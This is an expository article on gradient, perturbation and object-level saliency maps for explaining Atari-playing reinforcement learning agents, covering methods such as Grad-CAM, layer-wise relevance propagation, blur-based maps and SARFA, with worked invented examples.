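# Gradient, perturbation and object-level saliency maps for explaining vision agents

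## What a vision agent computes and what a saliency map asks

A vision agent is a trained system that takes images as input and chooses actions, one after another. Examples include a program that plays a video game from the screen and a robot that steers by camera. A saliency map is a picture, usually a heat map laid over the agent's input, that marks the parts of the image on which the agent's choice depends. Researchers make these maps because a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can tell why it chose them by inspecting its weights. A high score doesn't explain the choices either, since an agent may play well by relying on an accidental feature of its training environment and fail once that feature disappears.

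Saliency maps are difficult to check. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) notes that they lack ground truth, meaning knowledge of what the agent relies on that doesn't come from the map, and that different methods may give divergent results. Most of the research is on small networks that play Atari 2600 games, a standard set of test environments from an old home console.

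### From screen to action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first deep Q-network, or DQN, a design that many later agents build on. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the game returns points as a reward, and training adjusts the network to collect more of them. One of the paper's seven games was Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots at enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out.

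The game emulator produces colour images of 210 by 160 pixels. A preprocessing step converts each image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84, then stacks the four most recent frames, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Stacking frames adds information about motion, such as which way a torpedo is moving, and helps distinguish the many game situations that look alike in a single frame.

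A convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters across an image, processes the stack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layers of the enlarged version that became standard that year. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, the next has 64 filters of 4 by 4, and the last convolutional layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3. The result is a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. A layer of 512 units combines these, and a final layer gives one number for each possible action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints code for the same network. With six actions, the network returns six numbers, and the agent takes the action with the largest, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. No output stands for "enemy" or "diver". The whole network has about 1.7 million weights,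 which is very small compared with the agents of 2026, so findings about maps of such networks need new tests before they can be applied to large agents.

Other agents have different outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studied an actor-critic agent, whose network produces a raw score (a logit) for each action and a single number that estimates how good the situation is. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which determine the next action.

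### Policy, Q-value, state value and advantage

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A DQN takes the action with the largest output. In an actor-critic agent, the policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the actions.

The other quantities all concern future reward. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on from now, their discounted sum is

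R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of R if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is its estimate of R from situation s, whichever action one singles out; formally it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better an action is than the alternatives, and the textbook definition is Q(s, a) − V(s).

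If an agent always takes the best action, its state value equals its largest Q-value, so under that definition the chosen action has an advantage of exactly zero. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) subtracts the plain mean over actions instead, which shifts all advantages in a situation by the same amount and keeps their order. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) uses the same version, Q-value minus mean Q-value.

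The difference between a Q-value and an advantage can be very large. In a trained Seaquest agent, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15, while the gap between the best and second-best action averaged roughly 0.04. Nearly all of each Q-value reflected how well the game was going, and only a very small part determined which action the agent chose.

An example with invented numbers on that scale illustrates what this means for a saliency map. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right, and someone alters the image in two ways. The first change makes the oxygen gauge show an almost empty tank, and the second erases an enemy submarine.

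| Image | Q(left) | Q(right) | Advantage of left | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.02 | 14.98 | +0.02 | left |
| Gauge changed | 10.02 | 9.98 | +0.02 | left |
| Enemy erased | 14.97 | 15.01 | −0.02 | right |

The gauge shifts both Q-values by 5 and doesn't affect the choice, but the enemy flips the choice by shifting the Q-value of "left" by only 0.05.

### Which output the map explains

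Readers therefore need to know which output a map explains before they can interpret it. In this example, a map of Q(left) rates the gauge a hundred times as important as the enemy, while a map of the advantage gives the gauge no importance. Both maps describe the network correctly, but the Q-value map does not show why the agent went left.

Published methods explain different outputs, often without much discussion of the choice. Greydanus and colleagues draw two maps per frame, one for the state value and one for the policy, and the policy map sums changes across all actions. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) developed object maps to explain Atari agents to people, scoring the change in the Q-value of the chosen action. Wang and colleagues built a network with separate internal streams for the state value and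 the advantages, and could draw a map for each.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argue that none of the usual outputs isolates the reasons for one action. Their example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever the move, so a map of the state value or of the chosen move's Q-value marks the queen as important. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the played move, so a map that pools all actions marks the pawn. Puri and colleagues want a map that leaves out both pieces.

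The case of the queen is hard to dispute, but the pawn is less clear. If removing the pawn made the other bishop move better than the one the engine played, then the pawn was part of why the engine preferred its move, and a reader asking why it chose that move over the other would want to see the pawn highlighted. The right map and the choice of output both depend on the question.

A map of a state value is also limited because it explains only a prediction. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), its outcomes (the reward it actually collects) and its predictions (its estimates of that reward), and say that earlier work often confuses them. Their earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), discusses Shapley values,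 a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It argues that Shapley values applied to a value function explain the function as a predictor and do not account for how a feature affects what the agent does. In Seaquest, a map of the state value can show that the estimate depends on the gauge, but not how many points the agent would lose if it had to play a whole game without seeing the gauge.

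### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

An image classifier maps one picture to one label, which a person can usually check, but an agent's action in a single frame rarely has one correct answer. Mnih and colleagues point out that feedback about an action may arrive only after many thousands of time steps, and by then the agent's later actions have also affected the result. Huber and colleagues add that the reward behind a decision may not be visible in the current image. For example, a submarine that turns towards empty water may be making a mistake, or it may be preparing for something that has not yet appeared.

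Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, observe that researchers use saliency maps of agents to judge internal representations and behaviour over many frames, whereas they use maps of classifiers to judge how important particular pixels are for one label. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. A saliency map of one frame belongs in the last group, so it cannot establish a claim about the policy, such as "the agent has learned to aim".

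The input can also span several time steps. If an agent receives four stacked frames, a gradient map contains a value for every pixel of every frame, and the researcher has to show four pictures or merge them into one. A merged picture can mark the ball without showing whether the network used its position or its motion. The agent that Greydanus and colleagues study receives one frame at a time and keeps information about earlier frames in an internal memory of 256 units. They make their maps by altering only the current frame, so the maps don't show how the information already in memory affects the agent.

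### Three kinds of map

A gradient map uses derivatives to show how strongly a chosen output would respond to a very small change in each pixel or internal feature. A perturbation map shows how much the output changes when each region of the image is altered in turn, for example by blurring it or painting it black. An object map gives each detected object a single score, usually based on the change in the output when the whole object is removed from the image. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the score also has a sign, positive if the object's presence raises the expected reward and negative if it lowers it.

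Two related methods appear often in the same literature. Attention maps display the weights of attention units, so unlike gradient, perturbation and object maps, they are available only for agents built with such units. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network under rules that preserve its total. This makes it similar to the gradient map, although Beylier and colleagues count it as a separate category.

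### Four things to compare a map with

Fidelity is agreement between a map and the network's computation. To test it, one alters the pixels that the map ranks highest and checks whether the output changes more than when other pixels are altered. The result depends on which output one measures. Huber and colleagues give the example of the score display in Pac-Man, which is a good indicator of the state value but is not needed to choose the next move. A map that highlights the score may be faithful to the state value but not to the choice of action.

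Researchers can also test a saliency map against a feature they know to be decisive because they added it themselves. Greydanus and colleagues encoded an expert's preferred move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each Atari frame and trained agents to predict that move, while control agents got random hints. A good map should highlight the hints for the agents trained on real ones but not for the controls. However, a map can pass this test without being faithful. If an agent used both the hints and the ball, a map that showed only the hints would pass despite omitting the ball. Artificial cues also tend to be conspicuous, so a method that finds a bright dot may still miss a faint object in a crowded scene.

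Researchers also commonly compare saliency maps with human attention. Eye trackers record where people look while they play, and *CR-Eyes* (2026), which models how a player samples an Atari screen, uses one such dataset, Atari-HEAD, for its human comparison. Experts can also mark what matters, as chess players did for Puri and colleagues. Huber and colleagues object that such comparisons test whether a map matches human reasoning, not whether it is faithful to the agent. For example, a person playing Breakout watches the ball, but an agent may choose its moves from the hint pixels. A map that matches the person's gaze would then misrepresent the agent.

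Another criterion is human understanding, meaning whether people judge the agent or perform some task better when they see the map. Greydanus and colleagues asked students which of two agents had the more robust strategy, and Puri and colleagues gave maps to chess players solving puzzles. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure how convincing a map looks. In chess, a map that marks the pieces a tactic depends on will help a player find the tactic, even if the engine computed its move from something else. Conversely, a faithful map may be no help to a human reader if the network relies on scattered pixels.

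Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would need interpretation, because it describes pixels, while the explanations people draw from it are about balls, enemies and plans. Atrey and colleagues point out that several such concepts can correspond to the same pixels. They therefore test interpretations with a state intervention, which changes the game itself and then redraws the image, so that the new image is one the game could have produced. Huber and colleagues note that when an interpretation fails such a test, the test alone does not show whether the map was wrong or the person misread it.

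## How gradient maps are made

Gradient maps come from research on image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score that a network gives to one class. They began with a model simple enough for the answer to be obvious. If the score S is a weighted sum of the pixels in image I, so that S(I) = wᵀI + b, then the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network doesn't compute a weighted sum, but very close to a particular image I₀ it behaves almost as if it did. The first-order Taylor expansion supplies the weights:

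S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

Each entry of w is the derivative of the score with respect to one pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values and arrange them as a picture. For a colour image, they keep the largest value across each pixel's colour channels.

### From a Q-value to a picture

An agent has no class score, so the researcher chooses one of its outputs instead. For the Q-value of action a, the map is

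Mᵢ = |∂Q(s, a)/∂xᵢ|

where xᵢ is one of the 28,224 numbers in a DQN's input. The computation has four steps:

1. Run the network forward on the four stacked frames and store the activity of every unit.
2. At the output layer, set the derivative to 1 for the chosen action and to 0 for the others.
3. Apply the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, down to the pixels.
4. Take absolute values and display them over the frames.

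One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all pixels at once, whereas a perturbation map needs another forward pass for every region altered. But computing the derivatives requires access to the network's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs.

For an actor-critic agent, the researcher can differentiate either the logit z of an action or its probability p. The two maps differ, because the softmax function makes each probability depend on every logit:

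∂pₐ/∂x = pₐ (∂zₐ/∂x − Σ_b p_b ∂z_b/∂x)

When Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to generate a typical image of a class, they preferred the raw score to the probability, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. With an agent, the reader may want to see that dependence, because an action is a choice among alternatives. But the whole map fades when the agent is nearly certain, because the bracket in the formula approaches zero as pₐ approaches 1. Atrey and colleagues call maps computed from the logits "Jacobian saliency". The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of several outputs with respect to all inputs.

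A map of the advantage needs a similar subtraction. The gradient of the advantage is the gradient of Q(s, a) minus the mean gradient over all actions, so the oxygen gauge in the invented Seaquest example cancels out.

### What a large gradient means

A gradient measures the response to a very small change in a pixel's brightness, so it does not show the effect of a large one. Erasing an enemy submarine changes many pixels by a lot, and the gradient's linear approximation may not hold for such a large change. A large gradient of a Q-value also does not show that the agent would choose a different action.

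Small changes to a frame can add up to change the network's action. Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, used gradients to compute a faint noise pattern for a frame of Freeway, a game about crossing a road. Adding the pattern switched the network's action from "up" to "down", though a person could not see the difference. Such a pattern would never occur in the game. Greydanus and colleagues objected to gradient maps because the small change with the greatest effect on the output may have no physical meaning.

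Taking absolute values removes the sign, so an enemy that makes "left" more attractive looks the same as one that makes it less attractive. Keeping the sign only partly solves this, because the sign shows the effect of brightening pixels, not the effect of an object being present. If a dark fish in bright water has positive gradients, brightening the fish would raise the Q-value. But this would also make the fish blend into the water, so the positive sign may mean that the agent would be better off without the fish.

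Plain gradient maps are also noisy. In a network whose units switch on and off, a slight change to the image can switch some of them and make the derivative jump. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) found that the noise often mixed with the important features of Atari frames, and judged the plain gradient poorly suited to debugging agents.

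### Separate maps for value and advantage

Wang and colleagues applied the plain gradient separately to the state-value and advantage streams of their network, which they call a dueling network. Their maps are

|∇ₛ V̂(s)| and |∇ₛ Â(s, a*)|

where V̂ and Â are the outputs of the two streams and a* is the action with the largest advantage. They put the greyscale frame in the green and blue channels of a picture and the map in the red channel, so salient areas look red.

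They show two moments from Enduro, a driving game. The value map marks the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and also the score. The advantage map marks very little while the road ahead is empty, but responds strongly when a car is directly in front and the agent has to steer around it. This fits the distinction between how well the game is going and which action to take, though two selected moments only illustrate that distinction and don't test it.

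The network subtracts the mean over actions from the advantage stream's output before adding the state value, but the published formula appears to differentiate that output before the subtraction. If so, a feature that raised the output equally for all actions would show up in the map, even though it affects neither the Q-values nor the choice of action. Differentiating the advantage after the subtraction avoids this problem.

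Comparisons between maps from different moments also depend on how the researcher scales brightness. If the largest gradient in each frame is set to full brightness, a map with only tiny gradients looks as intense as any other. Rosynski and colleagues found that scaling each frame separately made the maps flash, while scaling over a whole video gave smoother transitions. They recommend whole-video scaling for comparing the value and advantage streams.

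*Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) computes the same kind of map for an agent's value and policy outputs in two scenarios, one about shooting and one about gathering medical kits. In the shooting scenario, the maps mark the area around the monster. The paper takes the maps as a sign of reasonable learning, but this is weak evidence because the monster is also the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

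### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how derivatives pass backwards through rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In an ordinary backward pass, the derivative passes through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the derivative arriving from the layer above to be positive. The aim is to treat each unit as a detector and show what it detects, leaving out evidence that lowers its activity.

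Simonyan and colleagues compared the ordinary rule with the rule used in the deconvolutional network, an earlier visualization method that checks only the sign of the backward signal. The table uses invented numbers to show what each rule passes on.

| Input to the unit | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
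| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an agent, the backward pass starts from Q(s, a) and applies the new rule at every ReLU. The resulting map can still contain negative values because the first layer's filters have negative weights. It is usually cleaner than a plain gradient map, but it is no longer the derivative of the Q-value, so it doesn't strictly measure local sensitivity. It also tends to leave out objects that lower the chosen action's Q-value, which may be the ones the reader is looking for.

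### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, reduces noise by averaging. It adds random noise ε to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and takes the mean:

M = (1/n) Σₖ ∂Q(s + εₖ, a)/∂s

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from n noisy copies of the input, so derivatives that vary between almost identical images tend to cancel, and those that persist remain. This requires n forward and n backward passes. For an agent, SmoothGrad adds noise to all the stacked frames. Noise that is too weak smooths nothing, while noise that is too strong produces a map of the network's response to screens the game never shows. Helmboldt's (2022) student thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, applied SmoothGrad to a DQN that plays Breakout.

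Integrated gradients deal with a different weakness. The gradient at the actual image can be close to zero even though a feature has already had a large effect on the output. The method therefore starts from a baseline image s′, often a black screen, moves in a straight line to the real image s, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂Q(s′ + t(s − s′), a)/∂xᵢ dt

The researcher approximates the integral with a few dozen steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. The pixel scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a). If the Q-value of "left" is 15.02 for the real frame and 3.02 for a black screen, the scores add up to 12.00. To explain why the agent chose "left" over "right", the researcher applies the method to the difference between their Q-values instead.

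A pixel with the same value in the input and baseline images always scores zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, black objects and empty black space therefore never appear in the map.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses derivatives with respect to internal features instead of pixels. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each recording where one filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM gives feature map Aᵏ a weight, which is the average derivative of the chosen output over all Z cells of the map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

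αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂Q(s, a)/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the chosen action. The map is meant to combine where the network detects a feature with how much that kind of feature matters for one output.

Each cell in the standard DQN's final 7 by 7 grid covers a square 12 pixels wide when the grid is stretched over the input, and its value depends on a patch 36 pixels wide, which can contain several objects. The first layer has a finer grid of 20 by 20 cells, but its filters respond only to simple patterns. Sundar uses the last layer because deeper layers capture more abstract concepts. Rosynski and colleagues got their best results from the first layer and found that higher layers located features less precisely.

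Sundar argues that Grad-CAM "may not yield good saliency maps" for agents even though it works for classifiers. A classifier learns to connect images with labels, and pictures labelled "horse" have something in common. An agent may choose "up" in very different situations, for example to avoid an enemy, to reach a diver or to get air. Sundar offers an argument for this conjecture but no experiment. The argument is also incomplete, because Grad-CAM recomputes its weights for every image, and its formula does not include the other images in which the agent goes up.

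The averaging step is a more direct concern because it gives a feature one weight for the entire screen, while an agent often needs to know where an object is. Suppose a feature map detects enemies, and an enemy on the right favours the action "left" while an enemy on the left counts against it. The derivatives might be +0.3 in the right half of the screen and −0.3 in the left half. Their average is zero, so the enemy disappears from the saliency map even though it determines the action. How often this happens in trained agents is an empirical question.

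### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from an output, but it distributes a total instead of computing a derivative. For an agent, the total can be the Q-value of the chosen action. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is the activity of input unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight of the connection:

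Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes repeating this step from the top layer down to the pixels. Under this rule, a unit with zero activity receives no relevance, whereas a gradient still depends on the weight when the input is zero.

One version of the rule, the alpha-beta rule, multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that the condition α − β = 1 keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and contributions of 3, 1 and −2. With α = 2 and β = 1, its inputs receive 9, 3 and −6. With α = 1 and β = 0, a simpler version that *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also describes, they receive 4.5, 1.5 and 0. Both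 sets add up to 6, but only the first includes evidence against the output, so the map depends on the choice of rule as well as on the network.

Huber, Schiller and André (2019) adapted LRP to agents in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. According to the survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they were concerned that ordinary LRP highlights every possible cause of a prediction and so marks much of the image. Their version uses an argmax function to keep only the most relevant neurons in each convolutional layer. In the example above, a strict argmax rule would pass all 6 points to the input that contributed 3.

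The resulting maps highlight fewer areas and are easier to read. But the input that contributed 1 is missing, even though the network used it, so a selective map can mislead a reader who wants to know everything the decision depended on. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) later combined LRP maps with summaries of an agent's strategy, which show how it acts in a range of scenes.

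LRP is still used. Beylier and colleagues chose it as their main method because its maps are typically sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. They add up the relevance of all pixels belonging to an object and average over 50 inputs, rather than relying on how individual heat maps look. They also repeat their key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method.

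### What Rosynski and colleagues tried

Sundar compared several methods on a single frame of Ms. Pac-Man and found that they suggested very different reasons for the same action. Rosynski and colleagues compared six methods on four kinds of agent playing Breakout or Seaquest. Two agents estimated Q-values and two were actor-critics, and one of each pair had an internal memory. The methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two), and two new variants. G1Grad-CAM uses the guided backward rule inside Grad-CAM, and G2Grad-CAM multiplies the G1Grad-CAM result by guided backpropagation.

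The researchers judged the maps by eye. They called a method stable if its highlights appeared in most frames of a video, and guided backpropagation was the most stable in both games. Grad-CAM maps were often inverted, marking the background and leaving the objects blank. In Seaquest, Grad-CAM missed both the oxygen bar and the collected divers. In Breakout, it marked the agent's paddle better than guided backpropagation did, and it could show where the ball had come from because its feature maps combine all four frames.

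Their most convincing results concern programming errors, because the errors were in the code and did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a heat map. One Seaquest agent scored more than 3,000 points, so nothing seemed wrong from its score, but guided backpropagation showed strong, chaotic gradients in the value stream. The researchers then found that a layer there was wrongly connected and that the two streams were merged incorrectly. In another agent, the gradients from the output were zero, and the researchers inspected one layer at a time until they found the layers that had failed to learn.

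Other claims are less secure. One Seaquest agent stayed at a certain depth and shot left or right, and the maps showed stronger gradients around a fish in that zone than around two others. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the agent had memorized a routine and would cope badly if the fish swam differently, but they didn't test this by changing how the fish swim. They also report that the value stream marked the oxygen bar for an agent that had never learned to surface. That agent may have learned that low oxygen comes before the end of a game without learning how to respond.

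G1Grad-CAM produced readable maps of another Seaquest agent after 325 training episodes, while rewards showed no learning until about 1,500. But the maps were blank once the agent was well trained and scored 9,521 points. Such maps may be useful as an early sign of learning, but they can't be a reliable guide to what the agent uses.

None of the Grad-CAM methods showed a visible connection between the highlighted objects and the chosen action. The researchers had expected a particular fish to stand out when the agent swam away from it or aimed at it, but it did not. They suspect that averaging over feature maps hides the small differences that determine an action. The result fits Sundar's conjecture and the averaging explanations equally well.

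Rosynski and colleagues also dispute the claim, based on image classifiers, that guided backpropagation merely detects edges and ignores what the network has learned. They found that its maps differed between the value and advantage streams of the same network, which edge detection alone could not explain. But they did not repeat the test behind the claim, which replaces the learned weights with random ones. They also observed positive gradients on objects and negative gradients around them, a pattern they compared to a Laplacian filter, which is a standard edge detector. They propose that the network has learned a similar filter for whole features, but ordinary edge detection could produce much the same pattern.

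### Newer networks and use in training

These trials used small convolutional networks. Transformers divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. They are also differentiable, so the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need no new formula. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features, which the researcher must assemble from the patches, and LRP needs extra rules for the attention layers.

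Some researchers use gradient maps to train agents rather than explain them, an approach used in saliency-guided Q-networks in 2022. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient of a Q-value with respect to the image, keep the highest-ranked pixels and mask the rest. They then train the part of the network that processes images so that its output for the masked image can be used to predict what comes next and which action led there. They report state-of-the-art results on 16 control tasks for their full system, which also changes how the policy learns. Better performance would show that the masks help training, but it would not establish that each map correctly explains an action.

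## How perturbation maps are made

Unlike gradient maps, perturbation maps need access only to the agent's inputs and outputs, so they also work for programs without usable derivatives. Puri and colleagues could therefore use them to explain Stockfish, a chess engine that chooses its moves by searching through possible positions.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the simplest version for image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a classifier responded to an object or to its surroundings, so they covered one part of the photograph after another with a grey square and monitored the output. For an agent, the procedure is:

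1. Run the network on the original frame s and record Q(s, a) for the action to be explained.
2. Cover a square patch of n by n pixels with one colour, which gives an altered frame s′.
3. Run the network on s′ and record Q(s′, a).
4. Give every pixel under the patch the score S = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a).
5. Move the patch and repeat until it has covered the whole frame.

A positive score means the Q-value fell when the patch hid that part of the screen. In the invented Seaquest example, the enemy's pixels score 0.05 on a map of Q(left). *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* computes 1 − Q(s′, a) instead. This differs from S only by a constant, so the two maps are identical after rescaling.

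The number of runs depends on patch size. If patches don't overlap, an 84 by 84 pixel frame needs 441 altered copies with patches four pixels wide and 7,056 with single-pixel patches.

### The blur method

Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region of the frame rather than cover it with a grey square, because a square removes information but also adds a new colour and four sharp edges. A grey square might even make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. Their agent's frames measure 80 by 80 pixels, and computing the score for location (i, j) takes four steps.

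The first step is to make a blurred copy A of the whole frame I, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood.

Next comes a mask M, a bell-shaped pattern of numbers between 0 and 1 that is centred on (i, j) and has a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The mask determines how much of the blurred copy to mix into each pixel of the original:

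I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the mask peaks at 1, the central pixel comes entirely from the blurred copy. The blurred copy contributes 61% five pixels away and 14% ten pixels away, so the blur fades out without an edge. When the mask is centred on the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels and gives the agent less certain information about where the ball is.

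The network then processes I′. If zₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame and z′ₐ the logit for the altered one, the policy score is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

S_policy(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

Greydanus and colleagues use logits because probabilities gave less sharp maps. Finally, they compute a separate score for the state value:

S_value(i, j) = ½ (V − V′)²

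The same network produces the logits and the state value, so one set of runs gives both maps. The videos show the policy map in blue and the value map in red. Squaring the change in output removes its sign and exaggerates contrast, since doubling the change quadruples the score.

Greydanus and colleagues describe their score as an approximation to a gradient in one direction, from the sharp frame toward the partly blurred one. They hypothesize that this restriction makes their maps easier to interpret than ordinary gradient maps. Because blurring changes the image by a finite amount, the score can also capture effects that appear only after a large enough change.

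### The cost of one map

Scoring every pixel of an 80 × 80 frame would take 6,400 perturbed frames. Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives a 16 × 16 grid and takes 256 forward passes on perturbed frames, plus one on the original. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the game screen. The coarse grid loses little detail because the blur at each location extends beyond the neighbouring grid points.

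For a 2,000-frame video, the length Greydanus and colleagues used to study their strongest agents, the blur method needs 512,000 perturbed passes, while gradient maps need 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes. The running times can differ by a smaller factor than these counts, because the altered copies of a frame don't depend on one another and a graphics processor can handle many together.

### Perturbing the memory

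The agent's memory is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, and its contents have no location on the screen, so there is no region to blur. Greydanus and colleagues instead shrank every value in the layer's cell state by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. This gives one score for each moment rather than a picture. In Pong and Breakout, the score peaked just before the ball touched the paddle. They called this finding preliminary, since the policy may be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

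### Why counting every action is a fault

The policy score of the blur method is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits of all actions, including those the agent would almost never choose. If blurring one region lowers the chosen action's logit by 1, and blurring another raises the logit of a very unlikely action by 2, the scores are 0.5 and 2. The map then gives four times as much weight to the second region, which had almost no effect on the choice. If a blur raises all the logits by the same amount, the action probabilities don't change, but the region still gets a positive score.

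The fault matters more for a DQN, which has Q-values instead of logits, because anything that affects the state value shifts all the Q-values together. In the Seaquest example, the oxygen gauge scores 25 and the enemy 0.0017, so the map would show only the gauge.

Huber and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the blur but scoring only the chosen action. The maps then depended far more on the weights of the network's last layer, which turn internal features into action values.

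### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to correct the fault. SARFA is a scoring formula, so it works with any way of altering the frame. They removed pieces in chess and Go and used the blur in Atari games. The formula needs no extra passes because it uses the Q-values that the perturbed runs already provide.

The formula has one part for each of two requirements. A feature should be specific, meaning that removing it makes the chosen action worse compared with the alternatives. To measure this, SARFA converts the Q-values into proportions with the softmax function and takes the drop for the chosen action â:

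P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves P unchanged, so a feature that affects only the state value, such as the oxygen gauge in the example, gets Δp = 0.

But Δp alone doesn't exclude a feature whose removal merely improves some other action. The proportions add up to 1, so if one alternative gains, the chosen action loses. A feature should therefore also be relevant, which for Puri and colleagues means that removing it doesn't rearrange the other actions among themselves. SARFA computes a second softmax that leaves out the chosen action:

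P_rem(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_{b ≠ â} exp Q(s, b), for a ≠ â

It then compares the results before and after the alteration with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D = Σ_{a ≠ â} P_rem(s′, a) ln [P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

D is zero if the alternatives keep their proportions, and it has no upper limit in general. The formula K = 1 / (1 + D) converts it into a similarity that is 1 when nothing has changed and approaches 0 as D grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, a kind of average that is low if either part is low:

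S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An invented example with three actions shows how the formulas differ. The agent chooses "left" in the original frame. The last three columns give the altered feature's score under occlusion, under the blur method's squared distance (applied to Q-values) and under SARFA.

| Image | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(fire) | Drop in Q(left) | Squared distance | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
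| Original | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Gauge changed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Enemy erased | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Fish erased | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.37 |

The squared distance ranks the gauge highest and the enemy lowest. The drop in Q(left) can't separate the gauge from the enemy. SARFA removes the gauge and ranks the enemy highest, as intended.

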